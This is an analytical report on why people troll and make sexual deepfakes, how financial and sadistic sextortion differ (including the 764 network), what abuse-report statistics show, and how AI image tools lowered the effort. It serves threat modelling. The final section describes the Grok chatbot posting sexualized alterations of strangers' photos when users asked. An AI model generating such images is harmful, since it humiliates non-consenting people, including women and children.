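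Two experts, who didn't know which group each person was in, then judged whether the new comments were trolling. They judged 35% of comments to be trolling after an easy quiz and civil earlier comments, just under half when only the quiz was hard or only the earlier comments were hostile, and 68% when both were. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups, the difference can't be due to trolls seeking out hostile discussions.

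This result doesn't show that a third of the public would troll even under favorable conditions, because everybody had to post at least one comment and the experts' broad definition of trolling covered sarcasm and off-topic remarks. One of the "troll posts" predicted that Ted Cruz had a very good chance of becoming president. The experiment supports the claim that mood and other people's example affect rudeness, but whether they affect threats or sexual humiliation as much is a guess.

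Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16.5 million comments that readers posted on CNN's website over nine months in 2012 and 2013. Readers flagged 3.5% of these as abusive, and 26% of the flagged comments came from people with no earlier flags. Hostility seemed to spread within threads. A newcomer's comment in fifth place was flagged 2% of the time when none of the first four comments were flagged, and 49% of the time when all four were.

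The researchers then tried to predict which comments readers would flag. Given one flagged and one unflagged comment, a model that used only the preceding comments in the discussion identified the flagged one 74% of the time. A model that used only how often the writer had offended before was right 66% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The preceding comments were therefore a better predictor than the writer's record.

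There are a few reasons to discount this. The researchers removed banned users from most of the analysis because many were obvious trolls, which makes character look less important than it is. The 26% figure includes the first offences of people who went on to offend constantly, and it also means 74% of flagged comments came from people who had been flagged before. Some articles may have made everyone angry, in which case hostile comments would cluster together without influencing each other. The experiment doesn't have that last problem, so it is the better evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trolling has both innate and situational causes.

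Bad experiences don't always turn people into trolls, either. *Troll story*, by Volkmer and Gaube, found the usual link between trolling and dark traits. But according to Lubag (2024), in *Dark personality traits and specific humor styles are linked to online trolling*, social exclusion did not significantly increase people's motivation to troll.

### Paying to destroy someone else's money

A rude comment takes almost no effort to write, so it reveals little about how much the writer wanted to hurt anyone. Economists have measured that desire more directly by charging people to act on it. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people in a laboratory destroy, or "burn", other participants' money by giving up some of their own. Most of them did. But burners destroyed more of richer participants' money, and many burners, especially the disadvantaged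 ones, cared whether the other person deserved the money. Much of the burning may therefore have come from envy or a sense of fairness.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game to remove those motives. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and each then decided how much of an anonymous partner's earnings to destroy, up to 80 cents a round. Both partners could expect to earn the same, and nobody gained anything from the destruction. When partners could see exactly what had happened, 8.5% of decisions were destructive. In the other version, chance also wiped out some of the money, so a partner usually couldn't tell whether the other person was to blame, and 39.4% of decisions were destructive.

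Destroying money was free in that game. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) added a price and had people play only once, with equal amounts of money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these experiments, reports that each unit a player spent destroyed five of the other's. Even so, 25.8% of players paid to destroy a stranger's money when the loss could be blamed on chance, and 10% did when it couldn't.

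The players who destroyed money may not all have enjoyed it. More than half of those who did it when the loss could be blamed on chance expected the other player to do the same to them, so some were probably taking revenge in advance. To remove that motive, other researchers have let only one of the two players destroy anything. Jeon and Mago list experiments in which 15.5%, 11%, 4% and none of the players did so. On these figures, only a minority of people will hurt a harmless stranger for no reason, but the size of that minority is unclear.

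The review also covers experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. It fell again when they had to justify themselves to one another. The stakes in all these games are small, and losing some experimental earnings is much less serious than having a fake nude passed round at work. But a group chat may well make people feel less responsible in the same way, since each member can tell himself that the others were laughing too.

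### Ten people who made sexual deepfakes

Interviews with people who commit AI-assisted abuse can show what they think they are doing, which laboratory games can't. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 25 adults in Australia in June 2024 about sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. Ten were perpetrators, eight of them men, aged between 22 and 53. The other 15 were victims, 11 of them women.

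All ten perpetrators had made and shared such images, and seven had also abused real intimate images. None described any significant technical difficulty. One had searched on Google, found a website and uploaded a picture. Four motives came up in the interviews, and the two groups didn't name the same ones.

Only victims mentioned money. Four of them described people they had met online who made a fake from an innocent video call or a social media photo and then demanded payment. One man refused to pay, and the blackmailer sent the fake to at least one of his friends. No perpetrator mentioned money, which is unsurprising because a professional blackmailer has little reason to talk to a university researcher for a small fee.

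Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity, and it was most common among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One described a "little God like buzz" from finding out what they could make. Flynn and colleagues point out that curiosity was rarely the whole explanation, because every one of these perpetrators also shared the result. Someone who only wanted to know whether the tool worked would not need to share the picture.

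Some did want to cause harm, but only to a current or former partner or someone who had turned them down. A man the researchers call Eugene put fake nudes of his former boyfriend on three dating apps after the boyfriend cheated on him and left. Eugene thought he deserved it, and said he "wouldn't do this to just anyone". Another man, Jesse, sent fakes of an employee he had been involved with to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he had felt out of control with anger and was surprised at himself afterwards.

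Both perpetrators and victims described a fourth motive, the approval of friends. Luca made fakes of his male friends having sex with other men for stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris made a fake of a friend the group was already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Louis had shared real nudes of women he had slept with, as well as fakes. He said the real pictures were trophies, while the fakes showed off his skill and his friends wanted to know how he had made them.

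None of the perpetrators in these accounts said he enjoyed watching a stranger suffer, as a sadist would. Eugene and Jesse wanted their victims to suffer, but they were taking revenge on particular people. The others mostly wanted a laugh or a compliment. Victims often saw it differently. One woman thought her former partner had made the fakes to humiliate and control her, and another blamed misogyny and a desire to get a laugh from other men. Perpetrators have an obvious reason to play down their cruelty, so their accounts probably understate it.

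### Friends who approve, and excuses that help

Flynn and colleagues use two older theories to explain how people come to find this acceptable. The first is male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988. In this theory, some men abuse women partly because their friends make it seem normal. The friends may advise a man in ways that encourage abuse, pressure him to conform, or just share the attitude over a drink.

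In the interviews, the support was laughter, praise for a realistic image, and a lack of objections. Louis recalled that nobody told him not to send such pictures. The theory is about violence against women, but several targets here were men. Flynn and colleagues argue that it still applies, because mocking a man as gay also raises the status of the men who mock him. That seems reasonable for Luca and Idris, though the theory doesn't obviously explain the two women who made deepfakes. The interviews also can't show whether friends made these men abusive or whether men who already liked this kind of abuse found each other.

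The second theory is about excuses. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five "techniques of neutralization", which let people break a rule they accept in general without feeling guilty. Flynn and colleagues found examples of all five, though few of the fourth:

| Technique | The excuse | What it sounded like in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Something else made me do it | AI tools made it so easy |
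| Denying the injury | It did no real harm | It was just a joke |
| Denying the victim | She brought it on herself | She had put her own pictures on OnlyFans, so they were "fair game" |
| Condemning the condemners | The people who object are the problem | Anyone who calls this abuse is too sensitive |
| Appealing to higher loyalties | I did it for something more important | I wanted to fit in with my friends, or I was making art |

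AI has changed the first excuse most. A man who spent a weekend learning to fake a photo by hand would find it hard to claim that it just happened. The excuse that nobody was hurt may also come more easily, since the picture is fake and he can tell himself that nobody has really seen her naked.

These excuses matter most if people make them beforehand, because then they remove something that would have stopped the act, but they explain very little if people think of them only when a researcher asks. The interviews took place after the events, so we can't tell from them when people made the excuses. Ordinary people aren't the only ones who make such excuses. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers behind a later trolling study say that sadistic pleasure and a habit of rationalizing the harm make trolling appealing to some people.

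The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these interviews. A recruitment company sent invitations to people on its database, 33 replied that they qualified, and 25 took part for a small payment. Interviews with ten perpetrators can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. All ten were adults, so the study provides no evidence about a fifteen-year-old who fakes a classmate. It also leaves out anyone unwilling to discuss the subject with a researcher while parliament was debating a new law against it, and the cruellest offenders may well be among them.

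Flynn and colleagues go further and write that "essentially anyone could become a perpetrator". In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn says more cautiously that AI tools and the growing acceptance of deepfakes have given access and motivation to people who might not otherwise commit this abuse. This is plausible and consistent with the interviews, but interviews with ten people who made deepfakes can't show how many others would.

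### How many potential offenders are there?

The two explanations can be reconciled, because one is mostly about who is likely to offend and the other is mostly about how many people do. Suppose that 50 people in every 1,000 are strongly sadistic, and that half of them troll somebody in a given month, compared with 10% of the other 950. The sadists are then five times as likely to troll, which would show up as a strong link between personality and trolling. But there are only 25 of them among the 120 trolls, and the other 95, nearly 80%, are ordinary people.

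The result changes if we count messages instead of people. If each sadist posts ten abusive messages and each of the others posts one, the 25 sadists write 250 of the 345 messages, or about 72%. Banning those 25 people would remove most of the abuse but leave most of the trolls on the website. These numbers are invented, but they show why neither the correlations nor the CNN data can settle the argument alone.

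If the first explanation fully accounted for the behavior, the number of potential misusers would be small and fairly stable. A developer could treat it as fixed and estimate how much more damage each of them could do with AI, much as misuse frameworks already do for terrorists and hackers. If the second explanation fully accounted for it, the number would depend on how easy the tool is to use, whether anyone can trace the result, and whether other people are already doing it. In the example, a tool that doubled the rate of trolling among ordinary people would create 95 new trolls, while one that doubled it among sadists would create 25.

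For trolling and fake nudes, the second explanation seems closer to the truth. Flynn and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which about 8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image. A rare personality is unlikely to explain so many people. The survey was published in 2022, before today's tools were so easy to find. Respondents may have counted crude edits as well as convincing fakes, so 8% isn't an estimate of how many people would use a nudify tool, but it still suggests that a developer should plan for millions of possible offenders.

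The first explanation probably matters more as the harm gets worse. Bad moods make people rude, but it's hard to believe that failing a quiz would lead many of them to coerce a child into cutting herself, as members of the online network 764 have done. Nobody has run an experiment on this because it would be unethical. Even with harm this severe, a group might make cruelty seem normal to people who wouldn't have started alone, so the small number of offenders isn't necessarily fixed.

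A developer could use its own records, much as Cheng and colleagues used CNN's, to get some evidence on whether a tool creates new offenders. If most of the abuse after a release comes from accounts that had already broken the rules, the tool is mainly helping people who were looking for a way to hurt someone. If it comes from long-standing accounts with clean records, the tool is probably creating new offenders. New accounts would be harder to interpret, because a banned troll can open another one in minutes.

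## How does sadistic sextortion differ from sextortion for money?

Sextortion for money and sadistic sextortion can both begin with a threat to show a teenager's sexual images to family and friends. The financially motivated offender then asks for money, while the sadistic offender orders the victim to perform sexual acts or hurt herself, because he enjoys it or because it impresses the people who see the footage.

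An offender who wants money leaves a financial trail when he collects it, while a sadistic offender leaves mostly footage and boasts. Investigators have evidence that AI-made images have been used in blackmail for money, but there is very little public evidence that AI has played a part in sadistic coercion.

### Aims, demands and endings

FinCEN (2025), the part of the U.S. Treasury that fights money laundering, describes sextortion for money in a notice to banks. The offender uses a false identity to obtain a sexual image and then demands payment, sometimes within minutes. Minors typically pay $10 to $50 and adults $500 to $2,500. Many victims are adults, but boys aged 14 to 17 are especially vulnerable.

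In March 2025, the FBI warned about 764 and similar online networks that commit sadistic sextortion. Their members coerce victims, usually aged 10 to 17, into sexual acts, self-harm or cruelty to animals, and circulate the footage among themselves. Many members ultimately want a victim to die by suicide on camera, for the network's entertainment or their own fame.

| | Sextortion for money | Sadistic sextortion |
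|---|---|---|
| Aim | Money | Enjoyment, control or standing in a group |
| Demand | A payment, then often another | Sexual acts, self-harm or cruelty, often of increasing severity |
| What ends it | Rarely payment, but the offender may give up on someone who can't pay | Rarely compliance, and the offender has less reason to give up |
| Typical offender | Someone overseas, working alone or in a small group | A teenage boy or young man in a loose online network |
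| Typical victim | A teenage boy or a man | A teenage girl |
| Evidence | Payments, accounts that received them, messages | Footage, usernames, messages, group chats |

The U.S. National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026) warns that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail, so giving in tends to bring further demands in both crimes. They probably differ once the victim has nothing left to give. A blackmailer who wants money then has a reason to move on to somebody else, while a sadistic offender may continue because he enjoys the victim's desperation. This is an inference from their motives, since there don't seem to be good data on how long either kind of coercion lasts.

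Sextortion for money can also lead to victims' deaths. Two brothers in Lagos, Nigeria, blackmailed more than 100 people for money, and a 17-year-old American died as a result. A U.S. court sentenced each brother to 17 and a half years in prison. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have killed themselves after financial sextortion.

Some cases don't fit either column of the table. PERIL's *Victims Without Borders*, a research brief on sadistic exploitation networks, describes a 22-year-old Dutchman who coerced at least sixty girls and young women into making degrading material. He sold it in paid groups on the messaging app Telegram, so his money came from the audience rather than the victims. A threat model based only on whether the victim had to pay would misclassify him.

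### Does the money give offenders away?

Sextortion for money involves people other than the offender and the victim. A bank can notice suspicious transfers without seeing the images or messages, and FinCEN has asked banks to put a shared keyword in their reports so that investigators can find related cases. Someone also has to receive the money, and blackmailers abroad often rely on "money mules", who pass on the payments and typically keep about 20%.

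Some of these mules live in the United States, where police can arrest them even if they can't reach the blackmailer. In one case FinCEN describes, prosecutors allege that a group with members in Delaware and Côte d'Ivoire tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and received about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. In another, linked to blackmailers in Nigeria, everyone charged with laundering the money pleaded guilty.

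A payment gives investigators a lead, but a weaker one than it first appears. A $30 transfer from a teenager looks much like any other $30 transfer. Victims used to write things like "please stop" in the payment note, but offenders increasingly tell them to write something harmless, such as "for family". Gift cards, cryptocurrency and cash withdrawals make the money harder to trace, and if the victim refuses to pay, there is no transaction to trace.

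Payment trails don't seem to have made convictions routine so far. Between October 2021 and July 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a U.S. federal agency, received 8,483 tips related to sextortion, which led to 232 arrests and 16 convictions. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because several tips may concern the same offender, some may not involve money, and many prosecutions were probably unfinished.

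Sadistic offenders leave evidence for a different reason. Those who want a reputation have to let people know what they did, usually by keeping a recognisable name and showing others the footage. *British man sentenced to more than 14 years in Com network sextortion* (Otto, 2026) describes how police in northeast England identified a 20-year-old recruiter after receiving information about a blackmailer who used variations of the alias "Yuri". His three iPhones held more than 200 images, largely of self-harm and animal abuse, as well as threats to girls who hadn't cooperated. In a Florida case, the FBI found a thumb drive on which a member had sorted his collection into labelled folders, one named "764". Someone who blackmails for money has less reason to keep such a collection.

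Police may also be able to reach sadistic offenders more easily than financially motivated ones. PERIL reviewed 86 case records and found 27 offenders with known victims in another country. Ten of the 27 lived in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. But the records only cover cases that came to light, so they may overrepresent countries whose police look hardest. Each of the 27 cases also required at least two countries to work together. One British offender had 117 identified victims, only eight of whom lived in the UK.

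The payment idea therefore holds better for banks than for police. Banks can sometimes spot financial sextortion while it is happening, but they have no comparable role in most sadistic cases. The evidence in those cases is in private chats and on people's phones, where platforms may not look and police may not find it until long after the harm.

### The Com and 764

The Com, short for The Community, is a mostly English-speaking collection of online networks whose members commit crimes ranging from cryptocurrency theft to the sexual extortion of children. In a July 2025 notice, the FBI estimated that The Com had thousands of current or recent members, typically between 11 and 25 years old. The FBI divided the members into Hacker Com, In Real Life Com and Extortion Com, but said they often take part in more than one.

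764 is one network within The Com, although people often use the names interchangeably. *764 and The Com* (Daviess, 2026) repeats another researcher's comparison of this to calling the whole National Hockey League by the name of one team. A 15-year-old in Texas founded 764 in January 2021 and named it after part of his zip code. Police arrested him that August, and a court later sentenced him to 80 years in prison. The network split into smaller groups and continued.

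The FBI lists five common motives for crime in The Com: financial gain, retaliation, ideology, sexual gratification and notoriety. Financial gain is instrumental, and so is ideology, at least when the offender wants a political result. The other three are mostly expressive. The list covers hackers as well as people who abuse children, so including financial gain doesn't mean that 764 is run for money. In its notice on 764 and similar networks, the FBI mentions a desire for fear and chaos, sexual gratification, social status and a sense of belonging, but not money. It calls motivations "highly individualized".

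Status plays an unusually large role in sadistic sextortion because people can gain admission to the groups through abuse. The FBI's *Violent Online Groups Extort Minors to Self-Harm* (2023) names notoriety and a rise in status as the groups' key motivators, and says that most groups required newcomers to supply footage of violence or self-harm. The fifteen-year-old with the fake nude also wanted his friends' approval, but they didn't require him to commit a crime to join the chat.

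*Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, identified 33 people publicly charged in the United States in connection with 764 and two earlier groups, all of them male. Among members of 764 facing federal charges, 82% were under 25 at arrest and none was younger than 18. But the FBI puts the youngest Com members at about 11, so federal records probably make the membership look older than it is. The FBI was also running more than 350 investigations into 764 and similar groups at the time, so most suspects weren't in the court records.

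Girls take part too, and some offenders began as victims. Daviess explains that members may coerce a victim into abusing somebody else, so one person can both need protection and be a danger to others. A threat model that includes only "malicious actors" doesn't clearly account for someone in this position.

Recent sentences have ranged from two to 77 years. In August 2026 a federal judge sentenced a 27-year-old Tennessee man to 77 years, according to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026). It was the longest federal sentence so far for anyone associated with 764. Prosecutors said two of his victims had killed themselves. CyberScoop's *764 splinter group leader sentenced to 40 years in jail* reports that the leader of an offshoot received 40 years for abuse he committed for notoriety. In Britain, the recruiter known as "Yuri" received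 14 and a half years in November, while the man with 117 identified victims had received two years in August. That man began offending at 17, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the reports count

NCMEC's CyberTipline takes reports of child sexual exploitation from online platforms and the public. It received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists far fewer reports of sadistic online exploitation, just over 3,000, but that was up more than 125% from 2024.

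These figures don't show how many children either crime affected. A platform and a parent may both report the same case, and a single report about an offender's account may involve several children. If a child tells nobody and the app doesn't detect the crime, the case may not appear in the figures. NCMEC warns that offenders are moving conversations to encrypted apps more quickly, and that some of these apps send it few reports or none.

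The count of sadistic cases is probably the less complete of the two. According to the Irish Examiner's *Cases of 'sadistic' online sexual exploitation of children surges globally, experts warn*, experts think the 3,000 reports cover only a small fraction of cases, because NCMEC learns of a case only if somebody detects and reports sexual abuse material. If a child is coerced into self-harm and there is no sexual image, the case could easily be missed. Offenders' own numbers aren't a good substitute. The Tennessee man claimed to have groomed more than 2,600 victims, but he was posting in an online community that rewards boasting.

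Reporting has also changed, which makes the trend hard to read. The REPORT Act, a U.S. law passed in 2024, requires platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already had to report abuse images. NCMEC counts both kinds of sextortion as enticement. The law's effect is easiest to see in platforms' trafficking reports, which rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the law, so it is not evidence that trafficking itself became twelve times as common.

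NCMEC says that better reporting by companies largely explains the rise in sadistic cases. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) counted 1,093 reports in the first half of 2025, which leaves more than 1,900 for the second half. That timing fits NCMEC's explanation, since a few platforms learning to recognise the abuse could produce such a jump, but it could equally come from a wave of new abuse.

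There is more reason to think that sextortion for money is really growing. The FBI, which takes complaints separately, received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and other extortion in 2024, 59% more than in 2023. That total includes other kinds of extortion, and publicity may have encouraged more victims to come forward, but a new duty on platforms wouldn't obviously explain the increase.

NCMEC received more than 80,000 sextortion reports of all kinds in 2025. If that total includes the 50,000 financial reports, about 30,000 were not classed as financial, ten times the number of sadistic reports. Sextortion that isn't for money is therefore not always sadistic, and many of the offenders in those 30,000 reports presumably wanted more sexual images.

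### What AI has contributed

NCMEC also received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that it tagged as involving generative AI. This sounds like an explosion of AI-made abuse, but most of the reports were about something else:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images that Amazon found in AI training data | over 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in training data, from other reports | over 12,000 |
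| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without written prompts | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming or abuse through chat | about 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports concerned training data. Amazon's reports contained no information that could help anyone find an offender or a victim. Roughly 182,000 reports, or 12%, were about people making, altering or possessing AI abuse images, or trying to make them. Only 7,000, less than half of one percent, were about users who had generated or possessed such images, which is probably what most people would imagine. Those reports are serious, but the headline figure is a poor guide to how common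 such cases are. It also doesn't show how many cases involved sextortion, because NCMEC sorted these reports by what the AI did and not by what the offender wanted.

Direct evidence shows that offenders use AI in financial sextortion. According to a summary of FinCEN's notice to banks, the FBI has seen an increase since April 2023 in victims reporting blackmail with fake images or videos made from social media posts, ordinary photos or video chats. NCMEC also says that offenders increasingly create an explicit image from a child's public photo instead of persuading the child to send one. Four victims in the Australian deepfake interviews described much the same thing. Anyone whose face is online can therefore become a victim, even if they refuse to send an image. Neither agency gives the share of cases that involve fakes, so we don't know whether AI has increased the total number of cases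 or mostly replaced one kind of image with another.

The evidence for sadistic coercion consists mainly of warnings and advertisements. The FBI said in its 2023 notice that advances in "content creation technology" gave offenders new opportunities, but it did not describe a case. Neves (2026) reports in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that monitors extremists online, found people advertising AI tools in channels linked to The Com and similar networks. One advertisement promised an assistant that would search databases for "victims", and another tool would supposedly find a person's private details in seconds.

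The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, and that people with technical skills are in contact with people who extort children. They don't show that the tools work, and the first was still in development. Nor do they show that anyone has used the tools to coerce a child. Neves also reports that some cybercriminals have actually used AI-made intimate images to harass perceived enemies, but that is a different crime.

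The cases add little evidence about whether offenders use AI. Otto doesn't mention AI in the account of the British recruiter, and NCITE and PERIL don't mention it in their case summaries. This is weak evidence that the offenders didn't use it, because a prosecutor who can prove blackmail from a phone doesn't need to establish which software the offender used. Some relevant cases may also be among NCMEC's 133,000 unexplained reports. AI companies might know more, but Neves finds that their published reports on misuse have focused on cybercriminals.

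Fake images may also matter less in sadistic sextortion than in sextortion for money. A fake can replace a real image in a blackmail threat if the victim's family would believe it. But a sadistic offender wants a real person to suffer, so a fake image could help him start the coercion without providing the suffering he wants.

### Extremism, child abuse or a status contest?

U.S. officials treat 764 as part of "nihilistic violent extremism", which the Justice Department defines as crime in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. The FBI calls 764 a form of "modern-day terrorism", and in December 2025 Canada became the first country to list it as a terrorist entity. Some cases support this view. Police in Oregon arrested a 14-year-old who had allegedly posted plans in 764 chatrooms for a bombing and mass shooting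 at a mall, and PERIL lists members accused of encouraging attacks in other countries.

The criminal charges mostly concern child abuse. Of the 157 federal counts in NCITE's data, 59% concerned child sexual abuse material and another 19% concerned the coercion or sexual exploitation of minors. Only one defendant was charged with conspiring to support terrorists. The UK's National Crime Agency likewise discusses Com networks alongside financial sextortion as part of the threat of child sexual abuse. The ADL, an American group that tracks extremism, notes that adult predators have joined the network and used it to reach children.

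Charges do not always show motive, though. Prosecutors choose offences that exist in law and that they can prove, and an abuse image on a phone proves possession whatever its owner believed. NCITE argues that without a terrorist designation in the United States, these charges may not reflect the full harm of a coordinated network.

Yet NCITE's own description of the members fits the third view best. NCITE says they often act less for a clear cause than for status in communities that glorify harm. Daviess quotes a teenage girl who had persuaded a victim to commit suicide and called it "a competition of who could do the worst thing". The two sides seem to agree on many of the facts. They differ mostly over the purpose of a label, since a terrorist listing, unlike a theory of status, gives the police extra powers.

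The desire for status is the better starting point for a threat model, which has to predict who will offend. It explains why members share evidence of their own crimes and why the network survived the loss of its founder. But Daviess also mentions people who join out of loneliness or an interest in sadism, and some Com networks do promote neo-Nazi ideas. The word "sadistic" may not describe every member either, because someone who wants only other members' approval might be satisfied with convincing fake evidence of a crime.

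The label also affects who notices the people involved. Daviess warns that young people drawn to these networks may show no sign of extreme beliefs, so a teacher or content filter checking for ideology could miss them. According to Neves, cybercrime and extremism teams at AI companies work largely separately. A member who both steals passwords and threatens a child could look like a minor case to each team.

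## What has AI image generation changed about sexual deepfake abuse?

In 2017, making a convincing sexual deepfake took hundreds of photos of the victim's face, a powerful computer and time. By 2025, it took one photo and a website that would make the first picture for free. The early targets were mostly famous women, partly because there were so many pictures of them online, but now anyone with a profile picture can become a victim.

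The drop in effort has also created an industry that sells tools for making these images. Nudify sites attract about 40 million visitors a month, and in the winter of 2025–26, users of a mainstream social network made well over a million sexualized images of women in nine days. A threat model based on profit describes the sellers of these tools much better than the users.

### From face swaps to a single photo

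The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted pornographic videos on Reddit in 2017 with famous actresses' faces in place of the performers'. He used a neural network, a program that learns from examples. People who copied the method trained a network on many pictures of one woman's face until it could redraw that face at any angle, then used it to replace a performer's face in an existing video. The network could redraw only the faces it was trained on, so targeting another woman meant collecting new pictures and training again.

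DeepNude, the 2019 app, removed most of that work. Its developer had already trained it on pictures of naked women, so it could take a photo of a clothed woman and invent a plausible naked body for her. According to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the app worked only on female bodies because its training pictures showed only women.

The most important change for a threat model is that offenders no longer need to spend hours on each new victim, as they did with early face swaps. The developer of a nudify tool does the hard part once, in advance, for every user, so targeting another victim takes almost no work.

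From 2022 developers also released general-purpose image models that anyone could download. ISD explains that most nudify tools now run on such models, which developers trained on billions of images scraped from the web, including intimate images that people never agreed to share. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can remove its safeguards, and no company sees what he makes. He can also adapt it to reproduce a particular person from a handful of photos. Since late 2022, researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models adapted in this way to depict real people. So skilled hobbyists still contribute to this abuse, but they now share ready-made tools as well as videos.

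MrDeepFakes, once among the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, gives some idea of the older pattern. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites university researchers' figures showing that the forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The average of about eleven videos per person fits an audience that keeps returning to the same celebrities. By contrast, a pupil who fakes a classmate needs only one picture, and hardly anyone outside the school would recognise her.

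### Why surveys disagree about how common it is

The available surveys give very different figures, mostly because they asked about different things. Döring and Le (2026) summarise two large online surveys by Umbach and colleagues, one on victims in ten countries and a later one on people who make or watch the images. The survey of 6,109 people that Flynn and colleagues cited covered both victims and perpetrators.

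| Survey | What counted | Victims | Perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published 2022 | Digitally altered sexual images | Over 14% | About 8% |
| Ten countries, published 2024 | AI-made intimate images | 2.2% | – |
| Three countries, published 2026 | AI-made sexual images | – | 3.2% |

The oldest survey has the highest figures, so the spread of AI can't explain the difference. That survey asked a broader question that could include crude edits, which probably explains much of the difference in the figures for both victims and perpetrators. The surveys also covered different countries and recruited people in different ways, so the differences between their percentages can't be treated as a trend.

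Even the 2.2% is uncertain. More than 16,000 people answered that survey, so about 350 of them, or 35 per country, said somebody had made such images of them. If one respondent in a hundred ticked the wrong box or wasn't paying attention, those errors could account for nearly half of the 350. But people can report only what they know about, and a woman whose colleague made a fake of her and showed it to his friends may never find out. Undercounting seems to me the more serious problem for this kind of abuse, but neither survey can measure it.

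The 2026 survey also found that 18% of adults had viewed AI-made sexual abuse images, more than five times the share who admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. Some probably came across a celebrity fake by accident, but many more people still seem to view these images than make them.

### Politicians and children

Because anyone can now be a target, some researchers have started to check particular groups. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity photos and similar material. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

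"Associated with" includes several kinds of search result. Only eight members, all women and about 3% of the women in Parliament, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that showed their biography or official portrait next to a link to a nudify tool. Some of the remaining results were leftover search entries, and a few may never have led to an image, because website owners use politicians' names to attract searches. The pages with portraits are also worrying because they encourage visitors to make a picture that doesn't exist yet.

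For children, the best recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. They found 3,443 AI-made videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65% of those videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

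The jump from 13 videos shows that realistic video became easy to make, but it doesn't measure how many children were harmed. The IWF stresses that AI material is still a small share of what it deals with. Its totals are also a poor guide to abuse in schools. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old is illegal in Britain whoever makes it, but IWF analysts may never see one that stays in a class group chat.

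There is better evidence that little stops a pupil from using the tools. ISD tested 163 nudify sites accessible from the UK in April 2026. Two checked that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button saying so, and 100 did neither. A TikTok video promoting one tool told viewers they could upload a photo of their "crush", and spam accounts on X advertised a tool underneath pictures of a visibly underage girl.

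### What it does to victims

Victims of image-based sexual abuse often report depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, as well as lost jobs, damaged reputations and isolation, according to research reviewed by Eaton, Scott and colleagues in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. Most of that research covers all image-based abuse, including real photos that former partners shared, so it doesn't establish whether fakes hurt victims less than real pictures do. Döring and Le report that women describe more emotional and professional harm from deepfakes than men do. They also point out that a face swap has a second victim, the performer whose body appears in the video without her consent or any payment.

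A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everybody knows it is fake, though it may then do little damage as blackmail. When a pupil uses an app to make a fake of a girl and it circulates in a group chat, the classmates there know how it was made, but she still has to sit in a room with people who have looked at it and laughed.

Eaton and colleagues also ran an experiment on how other people judge this harm. They showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the UK and Australia computer-generated nude images and asked how much the victim was to blame and how badly the victim had been harmed. Participants thought women were harmed more than men. Male participants saw less harm than female participants did, and held the perpetrator less responsible. Americans blamed victims more than British and Australian participants did, and thought that making such an image harmed a Black woman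 less than a white or Asian woman.

These opinions about harm don't measure how much anyone suffers. But men also commit most of this abuse, so the group most likely to make the pictures takes them least seriously. This makes it easier to believe the excuse, given in the Australian interviews, that it was only a joke.

### Grok and the winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. It has its own account on X, so any user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and ask it to alter the picture. Grok then posted the altered version as a public reply. On X, the pupil could have made the fake image of his classmate with one typed sentence instead of three steps.

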